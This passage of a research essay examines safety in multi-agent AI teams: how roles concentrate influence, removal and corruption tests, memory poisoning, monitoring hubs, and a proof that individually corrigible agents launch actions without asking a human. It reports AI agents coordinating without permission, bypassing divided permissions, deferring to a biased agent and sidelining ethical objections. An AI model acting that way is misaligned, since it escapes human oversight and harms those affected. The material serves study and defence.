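Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that it would help to know whether Anthropic uses similar subagent training. The most direct test of such training's effect would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they practise working as subagents, then give both a message board and a set of impossible tasks. OpenAI is already building training environments that teach models to distrust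 unauthorized instructions. If models trained this way still share information on a board but stop following orders posted there, then communication and deference are separate habits, and a developer could discourage deference without losing communication.

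## Whether roles concentrate dangerous capability in a few agents

The coordinators in the July 2026 incident had similar skills to the agents they directed, but more influence over what the group did. A team can therefore spread one dangerous capability evenly among its agents while concentrating another in a few. In most experiments on this question, designers use prompts to assign roles to language models with fixed weights, so the specialization comes from each agent's context.

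### Skill, access and influence

Suppose five AI agents handle a company's payments, and the danger is that they send money to an account nobody has approved. The numbers are invented:

| Agent | Success at the dangerous act, alone with every tool | Permission | Share of assignments it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Add an account | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | Release a payment | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | None over payments | 60% |
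| 4 | 90% | Read invoices | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | Write reports | 10% |

Skill is what an agent's weights enable it to do. To measure it, a tester gives each agent every tool and a full briefing and records how often it succeeds alone. The five agents are copies of one model, so they score the same. The formula for the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, also works here, with $s_i$ as agent $i$'s share of the total score. It gives 5 for this team. (It ignores the level of skill, so five agents that each succeed 1% of the time also score 5.)

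An agent's access depends on its tools and permissions. If only agent 1 can add an account and only agent 2 can release a payment, neither can pay a new account alone. A simple measure of concentration is the smallest number of agents whose combined permissions allow the dangerous act, which is two in this example.

An agent's influence comes from its position in the group. Agent 3 gives 60% of the assignments and the other four agents give 10% each, so the effective number of agents giving assignments is $1/(0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2) = 2.5$. Agent 3 has no permission to touch the money, but if agents 1 and 2 do whatever it asks, it can cause the payment by itself, and dividing the permissions provides no protection.

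*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's position in a network affects its influence. The researchers simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to say the same word. Every agent in a population followed the same rule, which earlier researchers had extracted from a language model. Once a population had settled on one word, the researchers made some agents always say the other. In the most unequal network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours and a few had up to 100. Overturning the convention there took a median of 3% of the population (300 agents) when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% (1,600) when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. The stubborn agents had no special skill in any of these cases. Choosing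 a word is much simpler than a dangerous task, but the same method would work for studying one.

### What a removal test can show

The result of a removal test depends on how long the tester waits. Take two teams, each with a hub and four workers, that finish 100 tasks an hour. The first team's agents have separately trained networks, and only the hub has learned to assign work. The second team's agents are copies of one model, and the hub keeps its notes on a shared board. With invented numbers, this is what happens when a tester removes both hubs:

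| Tasks finished | Before removal | Hub lost for good | Another copy refills the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Hour 2 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Each of hours 3–10 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Total over ten hours | 1,000 | 400 | 830 |

After one hour, both teams have lost 60% of their output. After ten hours, the first team's loss is still 60%, but the second team's has fallen to 17%. If the tasks were attempts to get around a security check, the first team would be much easier to stop. Repeating the test with the notes deleted would show how much of the hub's value to the second team came from its notes.

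A removal test can also miss an ability completely. If two agents can each open a locked door, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes scores falling to zero this way in teams where every role has an identical copy. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. Whichever of the two joins first adds the ability to open the door, and the other adds nothing. Each joins before the other in half of the orders, so each gets a value of one half.

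*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that one number per agent can describe every possible group only when the agents' contributions simply add up. A tester looking for a dangerous ability should therefore remove agents in pairs and larger groups, as well as one at a time.

### Containment, group capability and interchangeability

One argument for roles as a safety measure is that a specialist needs fewer permissions than a generalist, so it can do less damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI development could produce many services for bounded tasks instead of one general agent. Computer security has a related rule, the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the permissions its job requires. Ordinary software can enforce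 these limits, so they hold even if the agent is untrustworthy. A hub also gives the developer an obvious place to monitor the team, because most assignments pass through it.

This approach works best when one organisation controls the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation loses this control once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. Shared memory can also undermine the separation between roles. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) reports that attackers can poison shared memory, and that the damage is much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

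The opposing argument is that a group may be able to do things that none of its members can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the work, *New Report*, calls this emergent agency and lists it among seven risk factors. In the payments team, agents 1 and 2 each pass a test of what their permissions allow, yet together they can send the money. Dividing permissions means more agents have to take part, but the group can still do the harm. Studies of harmful tasks split across several agents support this argument, as does a real espionage campaign that Anderson describes.

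*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) objects that classifying risks, as Hammond does, cannot establish which interaction rules or mixtures of agents produce them. The argument shows that a group could be more dangerous than its members, but we need experiments to find out when it is.

Both arguments assume that it matters which agent holds which role. It may matter little if all the agents share weights, because another copy can take over any role, as with the cooks that share a network. Anderson argues that when one copy starts to misbehave because of its situation, other copies are likely to misbehave too, and therefore recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally from a different family.

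### Removing, replacing and corrupting agents

Experiments mostly support the interchangeability argument for skill, but not for access or influence. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared removing agents from language-model teams with replacing the models that ran them. Removing an agent lowered the success rate in 91% of cases. In every team with a central orchestrator, removing the orchestrator did the most harm, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing an agent's model typically had about half the effect of removing the agent, and 46% of the changes were improvements. Success therefore depended more on having an agent in the position than on which model ran it, though a much weaker replacement would presumably have mattered more. Access also mattered, since most of the workers' credit on a crafting benchmark went to the two agents that could use every available action.

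Skill does become concentrated when the agents run different models. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), models of several sizes proposed ways to solve a task and scored one another's proposals. The largest model contributed the most at every level of difficulty. This was true even when the system usually chose a smaller model to do the work, because the largest model's scoring improved that choice. Counting how often each model does the work would therefore underestimate the largest model's contribution. A shared memory reduced the largest model's share and generally raised the smaller models' shares.

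Agents may also have skills that their roles keep them from using. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team introduce subtle errors. The score of a three-agent programming team fell from 76.2 to 43.3. When the researchers changed the agents' instructions to let them challenge one another's work, the score recovered to 70.7. An extra agent that inspected every message raised it to 75.0. The researchers attribute the first improvement partly to the agents sharing a model, which lets each do some of another's job. So the other agents could have caught many of the errors under their original roles, but they hadn't been instructed to.

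The same study, the usual starting point for comparing team structures, found that one faulty worker reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams where everyone talked to everyone, and 23.7% in chains where each agent passed its work to the next. But the hierarchical teams also had several agents propose or criticise answers before a decision, and this redundancy may have protected them more than the hierarchy did. The faulty agent was also always a worker rather than the judge. In two of the other teams, corrupting an agent that gave out tasks did more harm than corrupting the agent that carried them out. In one of these teams, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

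A later experiment had nearly the opposite result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Flat teams still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for hierarchies and chains, because correct information could reach agents in flat teams by other routes. The two experiments are compatible if a hierarchy works well with a bad worker but badly with a fault on the path to or from its hub. In the later study, 21% of failures gave no immediate sign of a problem.

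*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) turns this idea into a design rule. If each agent may have up to $F$ faulty neighbours, it needs at least $F+1$ neighbours, so that it can ignore the $F$ messages it trusts least and still have one left. The reliable agents must also stay connected after every agent has ignored those messages. A worker that hears only from its hub doesn't meet the rule at $F=1$, because it has nothing to compare the hub's instructions with.

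Teams that can rearrange themselves also cope better with a faulty member. In *TopoDIM* (2026), corrupting one random agent lowered a fixed-connection team's score on a programming benchmark by 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 to about 0.4 points for methods that adapt the connections. The differences are small, and a random agent is usually not the hub. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) also found that rigid teams were affected most. Its method puts a suspect agent on standby and can bring it back later, so the team doesn't permanently lose the agent's skills.

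Many recorded failures also involve the hub. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,702 records in which a group's organisation caused or worsened a failure. In 81% of them, a moderator or hierarchy chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. Problems with assigned roles, permissions or access appeared in 23%. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) concludes that centralised teams typically fail because the orchestrator loses its overview of the task, not because the tools are too weak. A hub has more chances to fail because it handles more of the work, but the results still support the advice to watch it closely, provided the monitor can see more than the hub reports.

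### When other agents defer

Dividing permissions between agents helps only if the agents don't all follow the same bad instruction. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) with a chain of five agents that planned a patient's treatment. The first agent added risk scores, and the second recommended the correct plan from clinical guidelines. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a wrong plan. The fourth checked for problems such as allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

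When the last two agents were told nothing special about the clinician, the team chose the correct plan in all ten runs. When their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, the team chose the wrong plan in all ten, although the prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken. The clinician made the same recommendation in both conditions. The test used one clinical scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. But it shows that a few words in a prompt can give one agent control over the result without any new skill or permission.

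Roles that exist only in a prompt also do not reliably stop an agent from doing another agent's work. In another of the study's experiments, a "picker" fetched items in a warehouse and a "packer" shipped them. Each earned points for completed work and lost points while idle. The packer was faster and often had nothing to do, and the software did not stop it from picking. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs, while with GPT-4o-mini it never did. This flexibility is useful in a warehouse, but a role meant to keep an agent away from something dangerous has to be enforced by restricting the agent's tools.

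Access can also become concentrated without any designer intending it, so the rules for granting access can matter as much as who has it at the start. In the study, three agents shared a processor with 20 cheap hours, too few for all of them to finish. An agent that completed a stage could move another to the front of the queue. When promotions were free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other and finish their work. They used up all the cheap hours, and the second agent could not afford even the first stage of its job at the higher price. An $80 fee for each promotion made these alliances shorter and the failures rarer.

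### Narrow jobs and neglected objections

A narrow role can limit what an agent thinks about as well as what it can do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten of the tasks were to write consulting proposals, with scenarios based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was illegal. The teams had managers, specialists and interns, all running the same model as the single agent.

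With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams produced better business proposals than single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering the ethics. Other agents then ignored the objections and stopped emailing the agents that had raised them, so the objectors lost their influence even though they kept their skills. In the software tasks, agents that reviewed their colleagues' work tended to run the existing tests and approve the code.

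This is a problem for the containment argument, because giving an agent a smaller job can remove the context it needs to recognise harm. But a developer can restrict what an agent is able to do and still tell it what the whole project is for.

The gap was not the same for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks. It also almost disappeared in a task about treating patients with sepsis. In a task about recommending news articles, it stayed at 0.142. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. Across 90 different consulting teams, the form of the organisation had only small effects. Better training of the individual model can therefore make a team much safer, but not on every task, and the only way to know is to test the team. (Both Claude models are several generations old.)

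### Agents that would each ask first

An agent is corrigible if it lets humans correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still act without permission when together.

In their example, each of two agents controls an advertising campaign and can launch it, ask a human manager or cancel it. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Asking is worthwhile when the agent is unsure enough that the manager may save it from a mistake. If the agent's belief about the profit follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it asks when

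$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how erratic the manager is. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign, with a variance of 1, and $\beta$ is also 1. The threshold is 0.5, so each agent would ask if the other campaign were cancelled.

If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total profit is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the profits from running each one alone. Suppose campaign 2 is going ahead. Launching campaign 1 then changes the total by

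$$(0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2.$$

Agent 1 expects campaign 2 to lose money, with $u_2$ at −0.48. It therefore expects a gain of $0.4 \times 0.48 + 0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.384$. The variance of this gain is only $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, so the threshold falls to 0.16. The expected gain is above the threshold, and agent 1 launches without asking. It does so because a manager who is asked might run only campaign 2. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, and both launch.

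The problem can't arise if the total profit is $u_1 + u_2$, since each agent's contribution is then the same whatever the other does. It also can't arise if neither action is worth anything without the other, as when one cook fills the pot and the other serves. The concern is therefore with teams whose roles partly overlap or compete for resources. Specialists may be especially prone to the problem if each treats its own work as more reliable than the other agents'.

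The proof covers two agents with fixed beliefs that choose at the same time and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues say that communication or a hierarchy could make the problem better or worse. A hub that tells both agents to wait might solve it, but a hub with the wrong beliefs could tell both to launch.

### What tests of single agents miss

Testing each agent alone could not have revealed any of these group effects, and it can even give false reassurance about a single agent's behaviour. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, GPT-4o asked for clarification of ambiguous travel or trading requests when working alone. In a team that passed requests from one agent to the next, it never asked in three runs of each of the four scenarios. For example, it guessed which Springfield a traveller meant and went ahead.

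*AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that a team's structure affected some behaviours about as much as the choice of model. Systems that preserved information well as it passed between agents were not always good at resisting false beliefs or preventing leaks, and general tests of ability did not reliably predict these differences. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) argues that conformity can misalign a whole population, another effect that appears only in groups.

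Few developers publish tests of groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson noted that the safety reports AI companies release with new models included only one multi-agent evaluation, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. That evaluation was a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

The removal and corruption experiments measured performance on ordinary work such as programming, mathematics and translation, so they don't show how much dangerous ability a team would lose if one agent were removed. Most of them also used assigned roles, whereas agents with separately trained networks may differ more in skill and can keep skills that nobody currently sees them use.

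To test this directly, researchers could give a team a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and find the smallest group of agents that can complete it, first with their normal permissions and then with every tool. Comparing the two results would show how much protection comes from the permissions and how much from a lack of skill. Researchers could test every possible group in a small team, since five agents can form 31 groups and nine can form 511. With a thousand agents they could only test a sample, and they should start with groups that include the hub or the agents with the most permissions.
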